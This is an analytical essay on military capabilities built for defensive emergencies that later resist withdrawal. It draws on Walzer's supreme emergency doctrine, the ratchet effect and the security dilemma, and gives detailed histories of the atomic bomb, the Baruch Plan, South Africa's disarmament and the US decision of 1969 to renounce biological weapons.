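# Weapons and AI systems built for a defensive emergency that could not later be withdrawn

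## What a defensive emergency is and what withdrawal would take

A defensive emergency is a threat that people in power judge so grave and near that they build, buy or permit something they would otherwise have refused or put off. Governments have reasoned this way about bombs, biological weapons, mines, drones and software. The danger behind the decision can pass when a war ends, a regime falls, or an enemy programme turns out to have been smaller than the intelligence services feared. But the factory, the trained crews and the legal authority stay in place until somebody removes them, which is separate work with its own costs and opponents.

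British air policy in the Second World War shows how a wartime measure can outlast the emergency that might have excused it. In June 1940 a directive still forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November, after the German raid on Coventry, the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command had orders to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 its aiming points were built-up areas rather than dockyards or aircraft factories. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the American political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) dates the danger that might have excused this to the two years from the summer of 1940, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. That emergency "passed long before the British bombing reached its crescendo", he writes, as quoted in Howl at Pluto's *'Supreme emergency' revisited* (2013). The campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and on Walzer's account the great majority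 of those civilians died without moral reason. It also set the precedent for the firebombing of Tokyo.

Eight cases raise the same problem for whole capabilities: the atomic bomb; biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969; anti-personnel mines, which a treaty banned in 1997 and some states have readopted since 2025; armed drones; loitering munitions, which wait over an area, find a target and destroy themselves in hitting it; stolen cyber tools, together with AI models that can hack; Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for analysing video; and the autonomous attack drones of the war in Ukraine. The biological weapons case matters as much as the others because cases picked for their bad endings would prove little.

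### Supreme emergency

Walzer took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and attached two conditions to it. The danger must be imminent, and it must be of an unusual and horrifying kind, meaning the enslavement or massacre of a people rather than a lost province or a heavy indemnity. Both conditions must hold, and even then they permit nothing while other means of fighting and winning remain. Walzer observes that people at war rarely agree on how serious a danger is, so they often argue from its closeness alone. He distrusts that argument and calls "emergency" and "crisis" "cant words" that prepare minds for brutality.

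Walzer was writing about attacks on civilians, so his conditions need some adapting before they apply to a decision to build a weapon. An order to bomb a city can lapse when the danger that prompted it ends, but a weapon built for the emergency still exists afterward. A government can use Walzer's conditions to judge when its excuse has run out, but not to decide what to do with the stockpile.

The main objection to the supreme emergency test is that it can be stretched to cover lesser threats. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, notes the realist's point that any political leader can construct a plausible case that they face a supreme emergency. According to Primoratz (2011) in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, Stephen Nathanson argues that the attacks of September 11, 2001 came nowhere near Walzer's threshold, yet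 many Americans would have found the phrase apt. *Dissent* reports that C.A.J. Coady calls the idea "too elastic" and adds that Walzer judged the British decision of 1940 with knowledge of Nazism that the war cabinet did not have.

Walzer's defenders reply that he drew the limits narrowly; Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, calls the doctrine "tightly cabined". The test does exclude some cases. Churchill, from whom Walzer took the phrase "supreme emergency", used it in urging the mining of neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore. Walzer rejects the claim and calls the operation a piece of expediency, since the war in the west had barely begun when the British laid the mines in April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day. Walzer made this judgment thirty-seven years after the operation. Primoratz would tighten the conditions until only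 the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land would qualify, and he points out that people can misapply any moral rule. That is a fair point about ethics, but the test is a weak restraint on a wartime cabinet because the cabinet applies it to itself.

Another of Bellamy's objections bears more directly on weapons. Ministers in 1940 seemed to face a choice between bombing cities and doing nothing, and he traces that choice to preferences the air force had formed some twenty years earlier. Hugh Trenchard, its first head, had wanted to strike the enemy's population since the end of the First World War. Another officer, John Slessor, argued in lectures between 1931 and 1934 for attacking supply lines, communications and headquarters, much as American aircraft did with great effect just before the D-Day landings. If Slessor's view had prevailed, the government would have had more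 options. A government in an emergency chooses from what its institutions have already prepared, which is a reason to be suspicious of the claim that there was no alternative.

### The four parts of withdrawal

Withdrawing a capability means stopping its use, destroying the stock, repealing the permission for it, and keeping others from having it. A government can do the first three alone, at least while the capability remains in its own hands. The last depends on everyone who might buy, copy, steal or independently invent it.

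A small example is the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile that the CIA supplied to Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army in the 1980s. The missile was effective. A senior American official told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the rebels had been bringing down perhaps one aircraft a day for the past year, and that he doubted the Soviets would be leaving without it. According to the same report, the CIA had at first objected to supplying the missiles, largely because it feared what would later happen to them.

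Washington could stop supplying weapons once the Soviet army was leaving, and American aid to the region did fall sharply. But the cuts also gave the rebels more reason to sell the weapons they had, as the Christian Science Monitor reported in *As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market*. American and rebel sources agreed that any large-scale retrieval would have to wait until a new government controlled the countryside, which might take years. In the 1990s, the CIA tried to buy back the Stinger missiles. In October 2002, one unnamed source close to the deals told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in *26 stingers retrieved 200 still missing*, that American forces had recovered 26 in a recent drive and that more than 200 were still missing. A specialist who spoke to RFE/RL doubted that even the CIA knew how many still worked, since the batteries and other parts would have decayed.

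So the United States ended its own permission but lost control of the other three parts. The remaining missiles belonged to others, who controlled their use, and decay probably retired more of them than policy did. Anything that does not decay, such as a design or software, would not become unusable this way.

### The ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs described a similar residue on a much larger scale in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American federal government grew in the twentieth century. According to a summary on Econlib, an economics website, Washington raised taxes, started programmes and took on regulatory powers during the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. After each crisis it gave up much of the added power, but never all of it. Higgs called this the ratchet effect, and Econlib also applies the idea to the growth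 of federal surveillance after September 11.

Suppose, for example, that a government's power in some field stands at 100 before a crisis, rises to 300 during it and settles at 150 afterwards. Officials can truthfully announce that they have given back three quarters of the emergency increase, but the government still has 50% more power than it had before the crisis. In the next crisis, its power rises from 150 to 400, then settles at 220.

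Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, identify crisis, ideology and constraints on government as the elements of Higgs's explanation. A crisis weakens the constraints, and people who have lived with an enlarged power come to think it normal. The crisis also leaves precedents that officials can cite next time. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs quotes the nineteenth-century sociologist William Graham Sumner, who held that an experiment on a society enters its life and "never can be got out again".

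The economist Tyler Cowen has a good reply, quoted at length in a 2014 Econlib post. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet its government is one of the largest in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western states were also well on the way to larger government before 1914. In the invented series, the fair comparison for the 150 is the level the government would have reached without the crisis. The crisis explains 40 points of the growth if that level is 110, and 5 points if it is 145.

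Cowen's point also applies to weapons. Ordinary competition and falling costs would have produced some of them a few years later anyway, so the emergency explains when they arrived and perhaps why they lacked rules, but not why they exist. The ratchet is worse for weapons, however, because the governments Higgs describes could in principle have returned to their earlier levels of taxation and regulation. For a new capability the level before the crisis is zero, so even after a sharp cut from the wartime peak, the country still has the weapon.

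### The Collingridge dilemma

Societies seldom refuse a technology early, even though doing so would avoid the difficulty of removing it later. David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 on how societies control technology, explained why. To avoid a technology's harm, people must know that the harm is coming while they can still change course, and they rarely do. Edge quotes him in *The Collingridge Dilemma*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

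The second half of the dilemma is mostly about people. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how individuals and institutions adapt to a technology until some groups have an interest in keeping it. For a weapon, these would be the manufacturer, the units trained on it, the officers who built careers around it and the allies who have ordered it. They need not be cynical to oppose withdrawal, because by then their plans assume that the weapon exists.

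The first half of Collingridge's dilemma, which treats early ignorance as the obstacle to early control, fits weapons less well. Weapons are built to do harm, so nobody has to wait for evidence that they will. People cannot know at the start who else will have a weapon in twenty years or what they will do with it, though sometimes they can guess. The CIA officials who balked at supplying the Stinger foresaw that missiles could go astray, but they lost the argument because the Soviet army was in Afghanistan at the time and stray missiles were a later problem. In a defensive emergency, people may foresee the harm and still decide that the immediate threat matters more.

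### The security dilemma

A government that does want to give something up has to think about its rivals. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the standard account of why this is difficult. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were half right but overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany.

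He uses two games to show the consequences. In the stag hunt, hunters who cooperate all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. If two rival states both hold a weapon, one state would rank the outcomes as follows, with 1 as the best.

| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
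| Both give the weapon up | 1 | 2 |
| We keep it, they give it up | 2 | 1 |
| Both keep it | 3 | 3 |
| We give it up, they keep it | 4 | 4 |

Two states that would both prefer a world without a weapon may still keep it, because each fears being the only one to disarm. This fear matters less to a state that could survive being cheated, because it can wait to see what the other does. Jervis stresses that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. In a defensive emergency, leaders feel their state could not survive being cheated, so weapons built then start out in the conditions least favourable to giving them up.

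Planners sometimes overlook the possibility that neither side will build. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on rival British and Russian railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but not if neither did. He concluded in favour of building.

"Defensive" can describe a weapon's purpose or its technology. In the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that even when a border is blurred, plenty of territory lies clearly on one side or the other. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. He considers a weapon purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter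 the enemy's land, as with forts, fixed guns and early-warning systems. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can only be used against planes that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they protected its advancing troops.

The same ambiguity applies to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Kallenborn writes in *Swords and Shields* that most of those used so far have had defensive jobs, including mines, the guns that protect ships against incoming missiles, and similar systems on vehicles. He adds that such protection can shelter an invading force, and that loitering munitions built to hunt radars are mainly offensive because they destroy the other side's air defences. A government can therefore be sincere about its defensive purpose and still build something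 that will serve an attacker just as well. Repurposing a capability, which means later using it against other targets or for other ends, often requires no change to the machine.

### Four questions

Three questions help in comparing the cases. The first is whether the threat was real, regardless of whether people believed in it, since a false alarm can leave as much behind as a real threat. The second is what the government decided when the threat passed. Often it made no decision, and the funding continued. The third is who else got the capability, and for what purpose.

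The last is whether anyone tried to withdraw it, and how many of the four parts they managed. This needs the most care, because the lack of any attempt to give up a weapon is weak evidence that giving it up was impossible. A failed attempt is much better evidence about whether it was possible, and a successful one, even for one country, is better still.

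## The atomic bomb after the German threat ended

The scientists who first pressed the American and British governments to take an atomic bomb seriously were mostly refugees from Europe, and they feared that Germany would build one. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. In the letter, reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Einstein's Nuclear Warning* (2005), Einstein first discussed uranium as a source of power. He called bombs conceivable but "much less certain", and said they might be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt pick someone he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial capacity, to keep the government in touch with the physicists, look into the supply of uranium ore and find money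 for experiments.

Einstein's letter to Roosevelt mentions Germany only in its last paragraph. There he wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. He left Roosevelt to infer that Germany might be seeking a bomb. Alexander Sachs, an economist close to the president, delivered the letter on 11 October, and Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee with a budget of $6,000.

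In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Frisch and Peierls (1940), told the British government in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that an atomic bomb was practicable and that no shelter would protect a population from it. They had no information that anyone in Germany had had the same idea, but the physics was public and a German plant might be too small to attract attention, so the lack of reports proved little. They argued that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. Since making the material would take months, Britain had to start before it knew whether Germany had started. They did not assume that Britain would ever drop the bomb, because the number of civilians it would kill "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

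This was a good argument for beginning, but a counter-threat has a purpose only while the threat exists, so somebody would have to keep checking whether it still did.

Fear of a German bomb was at its height in the summer of 1942. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, quotes a memo from Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warning that the Germans might be dropping fission bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence to go on and assumed, roughly correctly, that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. That summer the Americans moved from research to production, while the Germans gave the work a lower priority because they thought the effort too large and success unlikely for anyone.

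### What Alsos found

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, wrote in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while there were definite possibilities to the contrary. His caution was reasonable, because intelligence officers can rarely prove that something does not exist. But as Wellerstein observes, the uncertainty was also convenient, since the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that America was probably in a race with the enemy, but in June he spoke of the race in the past tense to some of the same men.

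Groves sent a mission of soldiers and scientists called Alsos into Europe behind the Allied armies to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. According to Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), the mission entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944, where its commander, Boris Pash, found several German physicists hiding in a hospital in medical clothing. They said little, and their letters and papers were more useful to Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist. The papers showed that the Germans had only just begun serious reactor work as late as August 1944 and had not yet achieved a chain reaction, which the Americans had done in December 1942. Goudsmit judged that they were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

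Goudsmit soon gave the news to Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific organiser, who passed it to Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith. Smith asked whether the armies should hurry to finish the war before a German bomb was ready, even if that meant heavier casualties. Bush told him that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he liked. Groves was more guarded when he wrote to the head of army intelligence in March 1945. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* dates the end of the last fears of a German bomb to April, when Alsos captured most of the German uranium.

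So a senior commander had an answer he could use in planning the land war, but nobody in authority proposed stopping work on the bomb. Wellerstein describes a gradual change in its purpose, from a deterrent against another country's bomb to a first-strike weapon against a country that had none. In June 1943, Bush had told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany.

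Alsos, a smaller effort, also continued after its original purpose ended. Robert Furman, who ran Groves's foreign intelligence from day to day, had planned to close the mission once it found that Germany had made no progress. Goudsmit wrote to his wife in December that he might be home around Christmas. Instead, the army gave Alsos its own permanent allotment of staff and equipment in January 1945, and Groves's officers redirected it to keeping German uranium, laboratories and physicists out of Soviet hands. Houghton writes that ore the mission had recovered in Belgium and France went into the Hiroshima bomb.

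### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was the only scientist known to have left because the German threat had ended. He had joined for much the same reasons as Frisch and Peierls. In a 1985 essay quoted in Miller's *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he recalled that he had wanted the bomb only to keep Germany from using one, and had never imagined that the Allies would drop it, even on Germany.

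In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same essay, Rotblat describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing from memory forty years later, but Groves testified similarly in 1954, saying he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge. The remark shocked Rotblat, but he stayed. When he learned late in the year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to go home. Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that its details were false, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

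Rotblat's biographer, Brown (2025), calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the essay allows, though "no less noble", in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*. Rotblat himself held to the main point. Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who exchanged e-mails with Rotblat shortly before Rotblat's death, reported in The New York Review of Books that Rotblat made up his mind because of the Alsos news, which reached him through James Chadwick, the head of the British team.

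Rotblat left the project, and none of the reasons he heard from colleagues who stayed depended on Germany. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists wanted to leave discussion of the bomb's use until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat counted all these scientists as a minority with a social conscience, and thought most of his colleagues were content to let others decide. His proportions may be unfair, because he was judging people whose choice he had rejected.

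### The Franck Report

Seven scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the War Department on 11 June 1945, five weeks after Germany surrendered. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) said that fear of a German bomb had been the main motive for the work and that they had lived with that fear until the last day of the European war. The Strasbourg findings were more than six months old when they wrote, but had either not reached these scientists or not convinced them.

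The Franck Report considered how the United States might stay safe without an international agreement. It argued that secrecy would fail because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. Buying up the world's uranium would also fail, since the Soviet Union was so large that it was bound to have some. Greater industrial power would give the United States more and better bombs, but an enemy with fewer might be more tempted to strike first. Without an agreement, the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". The report expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

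Franck's group therefore wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island, and to offer to renounce it if they would do the same. If international control seemed hopeless, the group recommended delaying even a demonstration, reasoning that rivals who did not know the bomb worked would join the arms race late and reluctantly.

Franck took the document to Washington, where, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Stimson falsely told him that the secretary was out of town. Compton attached a note complaining that the group had ignored the lives the bomb would save. The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

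The committee's scientific panel, made up of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, also made a substantive argument against Franck. In a two-page reply, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they said they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They leaned towards the view of colleagues who thought military use would improve the international outlook, and who cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. They also wanted Washington to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand and ask for suggestions on cooperation. The government followed their advice on military use but very little of their advice on consulting other countries.

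Franck's timetable proved accurate. It is much harder to say whether a demonstration would have made agreement easier, since Soviet spies were already reporting from inside the project and Stalin would have known how the offer had come about.

### The attempt at international control

Like the Chicago scientists, Bush and his deputy James Conant expected the monopoly to be short. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they had told Stimson in September 1944 that the lead would last three or four years at most and that security would require international agreement. Their thinking shaped the plan that a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal produced in March 1946. Oppenheimer did most of the drafting.

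The consultants rejected a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes their view that this offered "no prospect for security against atomic warfare". If each country ran its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to detect material secretly diverted from a legal industry. The consultants proposed instead that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of production, from the mines onward. A national plant for any of those stages would then itself be a violation, visible before anyone had built a bomb.

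President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid implying distrust of the Soviet Union, but according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, Baruch insisted on it. In his speech to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, he demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. The two sides never resolved their differences on three points.

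| Point in dispute | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Controls first, then American disarmament in stages | Ban and destruction of stocks first, then controls |
| Punishing violators | No veto | Security Council keeps the veto |
| Dangerous plants | International authority owns or manages them | National ownership, with inspection |

Each side proposed an order of steps that would have left the other exposed. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its research while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check what was happening in Soviet laboratories. Gromyko told the commission in December that removing the veto contradicted the United Nations Charter, according to a report in the Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. He called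 Baruch's claim that only would-be violators wanted a veto "light-minded".

American policy did not help the talks. The navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations, and in August Congress barred sharing atomic information even with Britain, which decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

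Better drafting probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's view forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb because he "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This is close to a textbook security dilemma, and Stalin and Truman had probably read each other correctly.

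### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date. Houghton blames the surprise on Washington, which after the war dismantled the organisation that had assessed the German programme correctly and rebuilt it without urgency. Franck and Bush, working from what physicists already knew, had predicted the date more accurately than the intelligence agencies.

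Truman's advisers saw the Soviet atomic test of 1949 as a new emergency. A committee of scientists under Oppenheimer unanimously opposed a crash effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon with no fixed upper limit on its power. Most of its members hoped that American restraint would set an example, and they argued that existing atomic bombs were an adequate reply if the Soviet Union went ahead. Truman then asked three officials to advise him, including Acheson and Lilienthal, after whom the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy was named. Lilienthal had grave doubts, but Acheson had come to believe that the United States could not risk being second. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would continue. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1953, eight years after Germany's defeat.

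The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 it was 12,187, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly count, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). That is a cut of more than four-fifths, but the total is still well above zero, as the ratchet effect would lead one to expect. Nine states have the weapons, and between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads sit on missiles at high alert. The total is still falling slightly because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, but Kristensen and Korda (2026) calculate in *World nuclear forces* that the stock available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

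### South Africa's exception

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given up all of them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union. South Africa's white minority government turned to nuclear weapons in the 1970s, when Cuban troops with Soviet arms arrived in Angola. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that if the country's position became desperate, the government had planned to reveal the bomb privately to a major power such as the United States, hoping to force that power to intervene. Engineers had completed six devices and started on a seventh. De Klerk ordered an end to the programme soon after taking office in 1989, technicians dismantled the devices, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. International inspectors later checked the records and found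 no sign of missing material.

Several things made disarming easier for South Africa than it would have been for Truman. The threat had receded, since Cuba agreed in 1988 to leave Angola and the Soviet Union was losing interest in the region. No neighbour had a bomb, so South Africa did not have to fear disarming alone. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without that assurance. South Africa's stock was small and secret, so no ally relied on it and few officers had built careers around it. Disarming also offered a way out of diplomatic isolation. The government was about to negotiate with the African National Congress and may not have wanted it to inherit the weapons. De Klerk stressed the improved security situation, which is compatible with that motive. South Africa kept the enriched uranium under international safeguards, so a later government that wanted to rebuild the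 weapons would not have to start from nothing.

### Would it have happened anyway?

There is good evidence that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb whatever the United States decided in 1944 and 1945, so a defender of the American decisions can say that stopping would have achieved little. Soviet physicists understood fission, and in 1942 one of them, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on the subject, which he took as a sign of secret work. But the Soviet effort was small until Hiroshima, and the device of 1949 closely followed an American design that spies had supplied.

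Few experts outside the Manhattan Project thought a bomb could be built soon. In 1945 the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists as they heard the news of Hiroshima. In the transcripts, which The New York Review of Books published in part, Hahn says he had not thought a bomb possible for another twenty years, and Werner Heisenberg at first refuses to believe the report. After the bombing, every government knew that such an expensive project could succeed. An American halt in early 1945 would therefore probably have delayed the Soviet bomb by some years without preventing it. It would also have risked letting Stalin finish first, which Franck's group did not dwell on.

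The other defence is that nuclear deterrence has kept the peace between great powers. They have fought no war on the scale of the two world wars since 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Franck and his colleagues expected worse, and suggested that the United States might have to disperse its cities. Deterrence is very likely part of the reason they were wrong. How large a part is uncertain, because this history has happened only once, and it includes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which luck played a part. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. Supporters of deterrence can point to this restraint, while SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, cites the conflict as a challenge to deterrence logic.

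The original case for the bomb was deterrence, which Frisch and Peierls argued for against Germany and others later applied to the Soviet Union. The later case is much harder to set aside. The German threat could end with a surrender and a search of the laboratories, but a state that keeps nuclear weapons to deter other nuclear states has a reason to keep them for as long as those states do.

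## Biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969

Like the atomic bomb projects, the British and American biological weapons programmes began with fear of Germany, but on thinner evidence. In 1934 the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed published papers that purported to show German agents studying how germs would travel through the Paris Metro. Historians have never established that the papers were genuine, but they alarmed Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, who pressed for research. In 1940 the government set up a small team at Porton Down, its chemical warfare station in southern England, so that Britain could retaliate if Germany used biological weapons first.

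In 1941 Stimson asked the American National Academy of Sciences whether biological warfare was feasible. Its scientists thought it was and recommended work on both defence and offence. The army opened its main laboratory for this work at Camp Detrick in Maryland in 1943. By then Chinese officials had reported Japanese germ attacks on their cities, so the Americans were worried about Japan too. In 1944 Churchill ordered biological bombs from the United States to hold in reserve, but the war ended before the factory meant to fill them began production.

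Germany turned out to have had almost no programme. Hitler had forbidden offensive biological research in 1942, and his scientists had done little beyond defensive work. Japan did have a programme, which had helped to justify the American one. An army unit under Ishii Shiro in occupied Manchuria had killed thousands of prisoners in experiments and had attacked Chinese towns. American officials shielded Ishii and his colleagues from prosecution in exchange for their data, which contributed to the American programme.

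### The programme after 1945

When the war ended, Congress cut the budget of the Chemical Warfare Service, which ran the American work. The budget was back at wartime levels by 1947, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a review of a century of treaties, and some officers wanted biological research on nearly the scale of nuclear research. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of using germ weapons. Scholars using Russian archives have recently concluded that Soviet, Chinese and North Korean agents fabricated the charge, though some historians still dispute this.

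Britain, which had its own nuclear weapons by then, dropped its offensive biological work in the late 1950s. In the United States, the Eisenhower administration abandoned the rule in 1956 that it would use biological weapons only in retaliation, and the Kennedy administration expanded the American programme.

The armed services showed little interest in the weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who spent years campaigning against the programme, explained why in the Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019). An army development command invented the weapons and then had to persuade one of the services to buy them. The air force could not calculate how many aircraft a mission would need, the army feared for its own soldiers, and the navy wanted to keep its ships clean. But the developers believed in the work, and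 their friends in Congress kept funding it.

Meselson opposed the weapons, and others rate them more highly. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, maintains that the American programme did produce usable weapons. *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's history of the programme in Issues in Science and Technology, likewise describes Nixon as ending it just when 25 years of effort had paid off. These accounts are compatible with Meselson's, because a weapon can perform well in trials even if no commander has a plan that needs it.

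### The review of 1969

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons on 30 April 1969. He expected criticism of the programmes to grow. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) traces much of that criticism to the Vietnam War, where American forces were using tear gas and herbicides. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered the study in May. That summer Laird told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two separate programmes together (State Department, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*). Dropping the term let officials give up one kind of weapon without seeming to give up the other.

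Kissinger's staff condensed the study in October, in the State Department's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*. They found "no clearly defined military utility" in lethal biological weapons, which were unreliable and hard to confine to a target. Retaliating with them would be slow, because a government would have to notice the attack, strike back and wait for people to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war they would probably be redundant. The programme had begun as a deterrent to Germany, but the staff saw a possible advantage for weapons that made people ill without usually killing them only in striking first at an unprepared enemy that could not escalate, which they described as "third world" countries.

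Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed keeping a full biological capability. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, defended it at a meeting on 30 October 1969 (National Security Council, *NSC Review Group Meeting*, 1969). Kissinger asked why the United States would need biological weapons if it was using nuclear weapons. Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe.

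Vannoy made a better argument, that if Washington and Moscow agreed on strict nuclear limits, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. The case for giving up biological weapons did depend on having nuclear ones, and it would have weakened if the nuclear arsenal had shrunk far enough, which has never happened.

Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had written to Kissinger a week earlier to support a scientific panel that wanted the United States to renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. The National Security Council met on 18 November, and Nixon announced his decision a week later. Under the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States renounced all biological warfare, confined its research to defence and backed the principles of a treaty that Britain had proposed in August. Laird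 was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Nixon also thought the decision would bring him political credit. According to Wampler, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

### Meselson's argument about cheap weapons

Meselson spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and toured the Detrick laboratory. He asked his guide why the army was making biological agents, and the guide said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson recalled in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he thought this the best possible reason to stop, because the United States gained from strategic weapons being too expensive for anyone else to afford.

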